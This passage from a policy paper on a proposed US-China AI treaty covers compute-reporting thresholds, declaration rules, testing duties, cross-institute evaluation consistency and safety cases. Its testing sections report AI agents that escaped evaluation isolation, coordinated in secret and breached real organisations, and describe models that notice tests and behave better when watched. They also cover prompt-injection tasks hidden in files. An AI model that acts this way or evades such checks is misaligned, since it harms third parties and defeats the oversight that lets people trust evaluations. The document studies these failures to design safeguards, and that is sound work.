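| Scher and colleagues | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Before the run starts | An international body | Banned |

Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the proposals require for runs above the threshold. Someone who wants to prevent dangerous models has reason to set the threshold for a ban low, because a mistake may lead to irreversible harm. A reporting duty lets the run continue, so if its threshold is wrong, the two states lose some warning but can lower the threshold later.

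### Which computation to count

The Commission generally expects developers to count all computation that contributed to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It does not need to count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a larger model that the new one learned from.

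Later training stages can add a lot of computation to the total. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and its developer adjusts it to favour the successful attempts. Suppose the model with 200 billion parameters produces 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. At two operations per parameter for each token, producing the attempts takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on them takes another 6 × 10²⁴, which brings the total from 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When the American developer xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had taken about as much computation as the earlier training. At that ratio, a run whose first stage took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would end at 1.2 × 10²⁶, and a rule that counted only the first stage would not cover it.

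A second company may also continue the training. In the EU, it normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company that added 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the example model would fall below that share, even though the combined total would reach 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the two companies were in different countries, each government would see only its own company's part. A treaty could require the second company to declare the combined total whenever it starts from a model that another company has declared.

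A compute threshold also needs a rule for counting operations. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of its numerical precision. Scher and colleagues convert operations to 16-bit equivalents and use the converted or unconverted total, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit operations, a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations at 32 bits would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ under the Commission's method but exceed it under theirs.

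A count of training computation also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions. Many models do better on hard problems when they work through them at greater length. The example model needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to produce 100,000, but its training total stays the same. A model below the threshold may therefore match one above it if its users pay for longer answers.

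But adding this computation to the training total would soon push every popular product over the reporting threshold, however harmless. A service running on 100,000 chips at the speed assumed above would use as much computation as the whole example run in about five days. A separate duty to declare very large deployments would make more sense, and a rival could use the same chip inventories to help check it.

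### How thresholds age

Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better training methods had halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Later work at Epoch, based on benchmark scores, estimated faster progress. But Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the measured gains depend on scale, and that small models have progressed much more slowly than people assumed. If they are right, using a single rate for models of all sizes will exaggerate how quickly small runs become dangerous.

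Meanwhile, Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. The table shows how a threshold starting at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to change to keep covering the same capability, or to keep pace with the largest runs.

| Years later | Same capability, if the requirement falls threefold a year | Same capability, if it falls sixfold a year | Same position relative to the largest runs, if they grow 4.5-fold a year |
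|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |

People can therefore agree that a threshold is out of date but want to move it in opposite directions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pressed the Commission to raise the EU's threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. He added that experts including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the EU expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, but that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

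Raising the threshold fits the wording of the AI Act, which targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It would be a mistake for a government worried about a fixed danger, such as help with biological weapons. A model that can give that help remains dangerous after better models appear, and each year developers can build its equivalent with less computation.

The rivals in the reference case may fear both falling behind and a particular capability. A state that fears falling behind wants to know about its rival's largest runs, so the reporting threshold can rise as those runs grow. A state that fears a particular capability needs the threshold to fall over time, which will cover many more runs, most of them probably harmless. One solution is to set two thresholds, with a brief notice required for runs above the lower one and a full declaration for runs above the higher one.

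Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for states to review the threshold at least once a year in Geneva, and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. The voting rule may matter more than how often the threshold is reviewed. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can make an urgent change for 30 days, after which either the United States or China can block it. If either did, the old threshold would return, even if it had become useless.

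The two states could instead agree that the lower threshold falls threefold every year unless both vote to stop it. A state that wanted to keep the old threshold would then have to persuade its rival. The fixed rate could still be wrong. If the computation needed were falling sixfold a year, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years, which is better than the 216 times if it had never moved.

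### Triggers other than computation

A reporting duty triggered by capabilities would more directly address what governments care about, which is what a model can do. But as Belfield points out, people often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even after release. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they use computation because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before a run. A capability trigger therefore can't require developers to declare a run in advance, though it can add a duty to report later. The European Commission can already classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models.

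If a reporting duty is triggered by spending, whether a training run must be reported depends partly on the price of computing. At $2 for an hour of one H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak speed costs about $140 million in chip time, and at $1 it costs about $70 million. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 generally covered a model only if it exceeded both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in computing costs, so a fall in rental prices could have put this run outside the law without any change in the model. Comparing rivals' spending is even harder, because a company that owns its chips or gets cheap state electricity can report a much lower cost for the same work.

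New York's final version uses the developer's revenue instead. This spares small companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company may raise billions from investors before it earns much, and a military laboratory has no revenue at all. In an agreement between rival states, a revenue test would exempt some of the runs that worry them most.

Scholefield and colleagues also review triggers based on the model's design or its data. Designs are hard to express as a number, and there is no standard measure of training data quality. The number of parameters is easy to state but harder for outsiders to monitor than computation. For the reference case, computation is the best main trigger because a developer can estimate it before the run and a rival can partly check it. The two states could also name their leading developers and require each to declare its largest run of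 the year, whatever its size. This would give some warning if a more efficient method let a leading developer stay below the threshold.

### When the declaration is due

The AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after it learns that a run will cross the compute threshold. Companies allocate chips for large runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. But a company that made its estimate just before the start could send the notice after training had begun. On 10,000 chips, the example run would have more than five weeks left when the two-week deadline passed. On 100,000 chips, the run would take about five days and could finish before the notice arrived.

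A rival state relies on the agreement for warning, so late notice matters more to it than to a domestic regulator, which may not mind much if the company is still months away from selling the model. If the rival needs 60 days to respond before a run ends, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips takes 29 days, the declaration must arrive at least 31 days before the run starts. A faster cluster would finish the run sooner and so require earlier notice. Quarterly reporting, as the Commerce Department proposed, would catch runs that companies planned long in advance, but a company could plan and start a run between two reports.

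MIRI's draft, published in two versions, requires a state to report a training run before it starts and then wait for permission. In Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a run is approved if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can keep extending that period and a state can appeal against excessive delay. In the version by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site, which would give each rival a veto over the other's large runs. The reference case requires only a notice period, during which the rival can ask questions but cannot stop the run.

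### What the declaration contains

The Commission requires very little information. A notification gives the estimated computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how the company calculated it. A company that claims an exemption should also describe the model's expected capabilities, and the Commission advises it to describe the design and data too. MIRI's draft requires far more, including all the training code and supervised access to all the data. The US requirements that Belfield described in 2024 fell between the two, and covered the company's security measures and safety test results as well as the run.

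A rival needs facts it can check, and the hardware method provides better ones than the formula based on parameters and tokens. Parameter and token counts would reveal how the developer designed the model, and the rival could not confirm either from outside. The location, the number and type of chips, the start date and the expected length of the run reveal less about the model, and the rival can compare them with other evidence. For example, a state might declare 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips for 53 days. If power readings show that the site ran at the same rate for 80 days, the real total was probably about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or the site did other work that the state should be able to explain.

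A rival could still learn from these facts how much computing power the reporting state can mobilise, one of the concerns raised in War on the Rocks. The state could therefore give the joint secretariat the exact figures and let the rival see only a range, such as 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would lose little detail, because the Commission already accepts an error of up to 30%, so a declared 1.8 × 10²⁵ could mean anything from about 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁵.

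### Who receives it

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. American and Chinese developers that sell their largest models there must therefore already declare them to a foreign authority. This shows that companies can operate under such a duty, but the EU's rules fall well short of the reference case. The Commission does not pass the notices to the US or Chinese government as a warning, and the rules do not cover models that nobody intends to sell in Europe.

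The recipient also needs enough staff to use the information. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began. On 29 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A small office can apparently send many requests quickly, but it is still unclear whether it can assess the answers.

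The two versions of MIRI's draft also differ on secrecy. In the version from If Anyone Builds It, the international agency keeps declarations secret unless it finds a violation. In Scher and colleagues' version, the technical body shares them with the United States and China so that each can make its own checks. The first arrangement protects companies better and works for a ban, where a state mainly wants to know that nobody has crossed the limit. In the reference case, keeping every lawful declaration secret would leave the rival with no warning, so the secretariat would have to pass on at least the size range and the start date immediately.

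### Correcting an estimate

A good-faith estimate can put a training run on the wrong side of a compute threshold. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, but with a 30% error the real figure could be above it, at nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵.

A treaty could deal with this by adding a margin. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the permitted error is 30%, states could require a declaration whenever the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ ÷ 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company above would then have to declare its run. Some declared runs would fall below the threshold, but declaring them would be a small burden if the declaration is short.

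The Commission also requires companies below the line to keep monitoring their use of computation, because a margin does not help if a company changes its plans. Suppose the same run uses 10²³ FLOP a day and should last 90 days. On day 60 the company decides to extend it to 120 days, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company now knows that the run will cross the line, so the EU rule gives it two weeks to report, until day 74. If the two weeks began only when the run crossed the line on day 100, the report could arrive as late as day 114, six days before the run ended.

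The earlier deadline gives more warning, but a rival can rarely prove when a company changed its plans. It is better able to estimate when a run passed a set amount of compute. The two states could therefore set a ceiling for each run at 30% above its declared total and require the company to file an amendment before passing it. For the example run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the ceiling would be about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 10,000 chips would reach on day 68. If the site was still running the same job on day 69 and the company had not filed an amendment, the rival could ask whether the run had passed its ceiling.

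A company should face no penalty for amending its declaration before the training run reaches the declared ceiling, since it would otherwise have a reason to hide changes. An amendment filed after that point would count as a late declaration. If late amendments also carried no penalty, a company could routinely declare a small run and correct the figure after the run had finished.

The EU can fine a company that fails to notify it and can classify the model on its own initiative, but rival states could not fine each other. MIRI's draft requires a state that discovers a run above the limits to report it and halt it until the international body approves. A reporting agreement could use a milder version. If the treaty required 31 days' notice and a government discovered an undeclared run by one of its companies 20 days after it started, the government could tell its rival and suspend the run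 for 51 days. This would give the rival as much time before the run ended as an honest declaration would have.

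## Setting the duty to test models

A rival can learn the size of a training run from a declaration, but not whether the model is dangerous, so the reference case adds a promise to test the model before release. That promise is weak if taken literally, because a state would still comply if one of its companies tested a model, found it dangerous, told nobody and released it the next day.

### Testing, disclosing, passing and acting

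People who call for mandatory testing usually also want developers to disclose the results, release only models that pass, and act when a model fails. A treaty should set these duties separately, because a rival can check some of them far more easily than others.

Under a duty to test, someone must run agreed tests on the finished model. A rival state can check the dates and the testers' records, and ask for a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If inspectors can see the file in use, they can use the fingerprint to check whether the company released the model that was tested. A developer might dispute whether a small update creates a new model that needs new tests.

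A duty to disclose also requires the developer to report on its tests. The rival can see whether the report arrived and covered the agreed topics, but it needs the underlying logs to judge whether the report is honest. The developer will probably object that the details are dangerous or secret. Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to be open about their purpose and methods but to withhold material such as test questions on biological weapons, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between rivals, even a score without details is sensitive. If an American company reported that its model could find flaws in industrial control systems, China would learn something about American cyber capabilities.

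A duty to pass tests forbids the release of a model that exceeds an agreed level of danger. If a rival trusts the score, it only has to compare it with the limit. But the developer can dispute nearly every judgment behind those two numbers, including where the limit lies, how the grader marked the answers, and whether success on an exam-like task means the model would help a real attacker.

If a model fails a test, a duty to act requires the developer to delay the release, add safeguards, restrict access or stop using the model. The rival can check whether the model is on sale and try it as a customer, but can't easily tell whether the company's own engineers are still using it. The developer may claim that a new safeguard has solved the problem, so the treaty must specify who decides whether it has.

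Outsiders may struggle to check compliance even with the duty to test. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of hacking abilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. China could not tell from what was disclosed whether an American developer had followed the framework.

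A duty to act when a model fails a test is probably worth more to the rivals in the reference case than a duty to publish scores. Each state mainly wants to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, and it can pursue that aim without knowing exactly how capable the other's models are.

### Which dangers to test for, and when

The United States and China have the most reason to test for dangers that cross borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that American and Chinese experts share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade control. It adds that technical research on the safety of the most advanced models is newer in China than in the United States, so American experts might at first share more than they learn.

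Hacking is harder to agree on, because both governments run cyber operations and neither is likely to give up models that can hack. They might still agree that no company should offer such a model to the public without safeguards. Testers would then have to examine the model twice, once without its safeguards, to find out what it can do, and once in the form customers would get. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that American developers already supply models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

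| When testing happens | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Gives a warning while stopping is still cheap | Later training may add abilities |
| Before internal use | Covers models that the developer never releases | A rival can't easily see when internal use begins |
| Before release | Testers examine the finished model, and the release is public | The developer may have used the model for months |

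The reference case requires a test only before release. A military laboratory that never releases its models would never have to test them, and a company could use an untested model for its own research indefinitely. To prevent this, the states could base the test deadline on the expected end of the run, which the declaration already gives. If tests were due within 30 days of that date, the company behind the 53-day run described in the previous section would have to test its model by day 83, whether or not it planned to release it.

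### Who tests, and with what access

A developer knows its own model best but also has the strongest reason to want it to pass. A national institute is more independent. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also allow testing after release. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give Britain's AISI early access as well, as IT Pro reported in *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. CAISI can work in classified settings, where testers may draw on secret knowledge about weapons, but a foreign government can't examine that work.

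Foreign testers would give more assurance, but they may not get access. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the United States had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the institute still depends on voluntary agreements, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan as saying that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If a close ally can lose access at short notice,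 a Chinese team has little hope of examining unreleased American models, and an American team would probably have no better access to Chinese ones.

Each state could instead test its own models while observers from the other watch the procedure without handling the model. Private firms from a third country could also do the testing. Singapore introduced an accreditation programme for AI testing firms in October, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined are developing ways to test models while keeping data confidential. If they succeed, a state might one day run its own tests on a rival's model without seeing the model.

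Another option is the embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside the company. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to admitting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who is there every day can follow a model through training, notice when staff begin to use it, and count how often the company repeated a test before reporting the result. A visiting inspector would miss most of this. But an evaluator chosen by an American company would give China little assurance. The joint secretariat could instead appoint evaluators from both states, though they would learn many of the company's secrets.

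How much access a tester needs depends on the claim being tested. A tester who can only send the model questions and read its answers may miss abilities that appear when someone removes the safeguards or trains the model a little further. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brings together scientists from China and Western countries. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for independent auditors to have enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims.

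### Whether two countries would get the same result

When each state tests its own models, the treaty works only if the same model would get roughly the same result in every state. The best evidence on this comes from joint exercises by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China.

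In the pilot, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) reports the model's scores on school mathematics and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

| Institute | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
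| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The mathematics results first differed by more than five points. The teams shared their code and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. On the reading test, the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions. If the reading test had measured a dangerous skill, with a limit of 80%, the model would have failed in the United States and passed in Britain and Singapore, even though the teams had all acted in good faith.

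A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine institutes or offices prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions. On average, a larger, closed model behaved safely in 46% of cases and a smaller, open one in 23%.

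The institutes had two other AI models grade the behaviour and compared the grades with human judgements. The AI grades differed from the human judgements in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter on tasks in Mandarin Chinese. An American and a Chinese institute using the same AI grader, each in its own language, could therefore judge the same behaviour differently.

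Chance adds to these differences. At a pass rate of 46%, the scores of two institutes that each drew a fresh sample of 156 tasks could differ by up to about 11 points through chance alone. Even a correct score can be misleading. Canada's team found that agents sometimes resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but suspected this was because they were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

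In January 2026 South Korea and Singapore completed a smaller joint test of whether AI agents could do routine office work without leaking data. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reported that leaks remained a risk even when nobody was trying to cause one. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, the network published a list of agreed practices in February. It published fuller guidance in July.

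NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators use the same criteria and graders whenever they compare models. They may vary the instructions given to a model if they want to find its best performance. But the guidance covers only tests that software can grade. It leaves out agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. A treaty on weapons and loss of control would need most of these. The network plans to address agents next.

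China takes part in writing international standards. In April 2026, Chinese and US delegates were among the experts who met in Singapore to consider ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard for testing generative AI that aims to make results comparable across countries. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) notes that such standards usually take several years to develop.

### Weak tests and models that recognise them

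A model may do well on a safety test because the testers did not try hard enough to draw out what it can do. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it can include improving the instructions, giving the model tools or letting it try many times. Suppose a model completes a step in a cyberattack in 2% of attempts. Testers have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in 10 attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. An attacker can make more attempts than that. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a July meeting, lists as a current weakness that evaluators often use a fraction of the computation that models use in practice.

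More testing effort eventually stops improving results. In the cyber part of the third joint exercise, doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes, though Seah and colleagues caution that stronger models might benefit more. Faults in the test environment may have affected the results more than the limit did. A search of the records found signs of such faults in 13% of one agent's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, for example, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open.

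A developer that wants its model to pass has no reason to fix a flaw in the test that makes the model look harmless. The treaty should therefore specify how thoroughly testers must try, as well as which questions they use. It could set the number of attempts and amount of computation the model gets, require testers to remove the safeguards, and have someone check that every task can be solved. NAAIMES also advises evaluators to refine their methods on one set of tasks and report results from another, typically 20% to 30% of the total. This prevents them from tuning their methods to the tasks that determine the score, but it makes the score less precise. If 50 of 200 tasks remain for the final score, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

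Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, a British firm that tests AI models, and OpenAI reported that during one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model remarked on being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Training against scheming reduced the covert behaviour they observed, but also made the models more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they noticed the test.

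Newer models are better at noticing when they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and at each of the three closed developers studied the newest model scored highest. The experiment measured whether models could tell the difference when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted.

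Counting only the models' own remarks gives a much lower figure. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of records. But Li and colleagues treat such counts as a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. In some, researchers altered a model's awareness of a test and its safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open models had little or no effect on their answers.

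If the effect is strong, it can change whether a model passes. Suppose two models behave dangerously in 10% of real cases but never when they recognise a test. One recognises 50% of its tests and the other recognises 90%. Testers would measure danger rates of 5% and 1%. A limit of 2% would stop the first model and let the second through, although they are equally dangerous in use.

A treaty should say what happens when an evaluator cannot reach a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. Counting a missing verdict as a pass would benefit developers whose models are good at spotting tests, while counting it as an unfinished test would delay the release and give the developer a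 reason to help build more realistic tests. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that replaces a plain score with a narrower claim about the conditions under which the result holds, and a disclosure duty could require the same.

### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had believed were isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20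 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. By then, the attack had been over for a week and Hugging Face had made it public four days earlier.

Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

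A treaty that required such tests without regulating the test site would multiply these risks. Good elicitation makes them worse, because testers remove safeguards and encourage the model to succeed. The consequences could be severe between rivals. If agents in an American test broke into a Chinese hospital or power company, Chinese officials would at first take it for an American attack and might not believe that it was an accident.

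The testing duty should therefore limit dangerous tests to approved sites and set conditions for them. NAAIMES recommends careful isolation and no internet access unless the test needs it. Sites should also control contact between agents, since OpenAI's agents worked together. Anthropic's failures began with a faulty setup, so someone outside the test team should check the setup each time. Staff need to watch the test as it happens, have the authority to stop it, and keep records where the model can't reach them. If a model gets out, the state should tell its rival within hours. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September would be an obvious route, if both agree to use it for this.

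A state must also be free to stop unsafe testing without breaching the treaty. If the testing deadline kept running during a halt like Anthropic's, the state would have to choose between running a dangerous test and violating the treaty. The simplest rule is to suspend both the deadline and the model's release.

A more isolated test site is often less realistic. Seah and colleagues gave agents imitation tools so that they could not affect the real world, but some agents noticed that the tools were not real. One agent created a false identity when asked, but advised users to employ "such simulations responsibly and ethically". An isolated but detailed copy of a real network reduces this problem but costs more to build. The two states could share the cost of one design and compare their results more easily.

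### A list of tests or an argument for safety

A treaty can set a fixed list of tests with a limit for each, and allow developers to release any model that stays within all the limits. Alternatively, it can require a safety case, in which the developer argues, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use, and an independent reviewer judges the argument. Other dangerous industries already use safety cases. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

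IDAIS would combine the two. Models below an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability close to an agreed red line, would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case strong enough to convince the scientific community, and states could require independent experts to approve it before further training or release. IDAIS argues that testing is too coarse to guarantee that an advanced model is safe. Even if a model does nothing dangerous in 300 tests, testers can be 95% confident only that it would act dangerously in less than about 1% of similar cases. With a million uses a day, that could still mean nearly 10,000 dangerous acts a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tests with no dangerous acts.

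A safety case can draw on other evidence. For example, a developer might accept that its model could help a hacker but show that the company monitors every customer and blocks suspicious requests. But a bad safety case can still look thorough. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was riddled with errors, and that those responsible for it had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

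In the reference case, suppose the two states agree on 600 tasks, 200 each on biology, hacking and evading control, with a limit of 40% in each field. Each state writes half the tasks and publishes a digital fingerprint of them in advance, so that it can't change them after seeing the model. The national institute runs the tests while the rival's observers watch. A new model scores 25% on biology, 35% on hacking and 10% on evading control, and the company releases it. The rival knows that the agreed procedure took place. But the hacking score has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so the true figure could be just over the limit. The tests also can't detect a danger that nobody thought to include. And the states must write new tasks regularly, because developers may train on any that leak.

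A safety case would require the company to explain how its safeguards work, which could help a rival or a criminal defeat them. If Chinese experts had to approve an American company's argument, they could delay a competitor's product by asking for more evidence, and the United States would suspect them of this even when their questions were sincere. If only the American regulator had to approve it, China would have to trust a judgement it could not examine.

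The list is therefore the better duty between rivals, and the safety case fits better in national law. The treaty could connect them with an early-warning level of 20%. The model above would exceed that level on biology and hacking, so its developer would have to write a safety case for those two fields and get a national regulator's approval. The rival would see only a few claims from the case that it could check for itself, like those Shih and colleagues discuss. One might be that the public version refuses at least 99% of an agreed set of dangerous requests, which the rival can test as an ordinary customer. Another might be that the developer offers the model only through its own monitored service. If the developer later published the model's parameters, that claim would become false and the developer would need a new case, but by then anyone could have downloaded a copy.

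## How regulating software differs from regulating other activities

A developer can't take back a model's parameters after publishing them. Sceptics of an AI treaty often cite this and other differences between software and the products that governments already control. Some of these differences are smaller than they look, and most concern the finished model. A large training run is less like ordinary software because it needs a building full of chips.

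### Copies that nobody can recall

In March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. Airlines had fewer than 400 of these aircraft, and each had a serial number and a known owner. Drugs are harder to trace, but when Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, pharmacies returned their stock and Merck stopped making the drug.

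A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer it in less than an hour. Anyone who has the file can make perfect copies at almost no cost. Running the model takes expensive chips, but eight H100s have enough memory to hold it, and renting them at $2 each per hour costs $16 an hour.

Many models never leave their developers' computers. Customers send questions to a hosted model, so the developer can switch it off for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. This makes a hosted model easier to recall than an aircraft, whereas a downloadable model is nearly impossible to recall. A thief could steal a hosted model's parameters and release them for download, so a state that relies on recall also needs its developers to protect the parameters from theft.

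### Updates that make a new product

A drug's formula normally stays the same while it is on the market, but a developer may update a model every few weeks. If each update counts as a new product that needs its own tests, testers may never catch up. If no update needs new tests, a developer could test a harmless version and then replace it with a dangerous one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced this problem with medical software that learns from data. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes when it applies for approval. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will test them and assesses their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but needs new approval for anything outside the plan. For example, a company whose software finds strokes on brain scans could get permission in advance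 to retrain it on images from a new scanner, as long as the retrained software still found at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans.

Aviation has a similar rule. In its guidance *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA tells companies that modify approved aircraft software to analyse what the change affects and how much they need to check again. Hardware makers also blur the line between a changed product and a new one. Boeing, for example, got the 737 MAX approved as a version of an aircraft that regulators had first certified in 1967.

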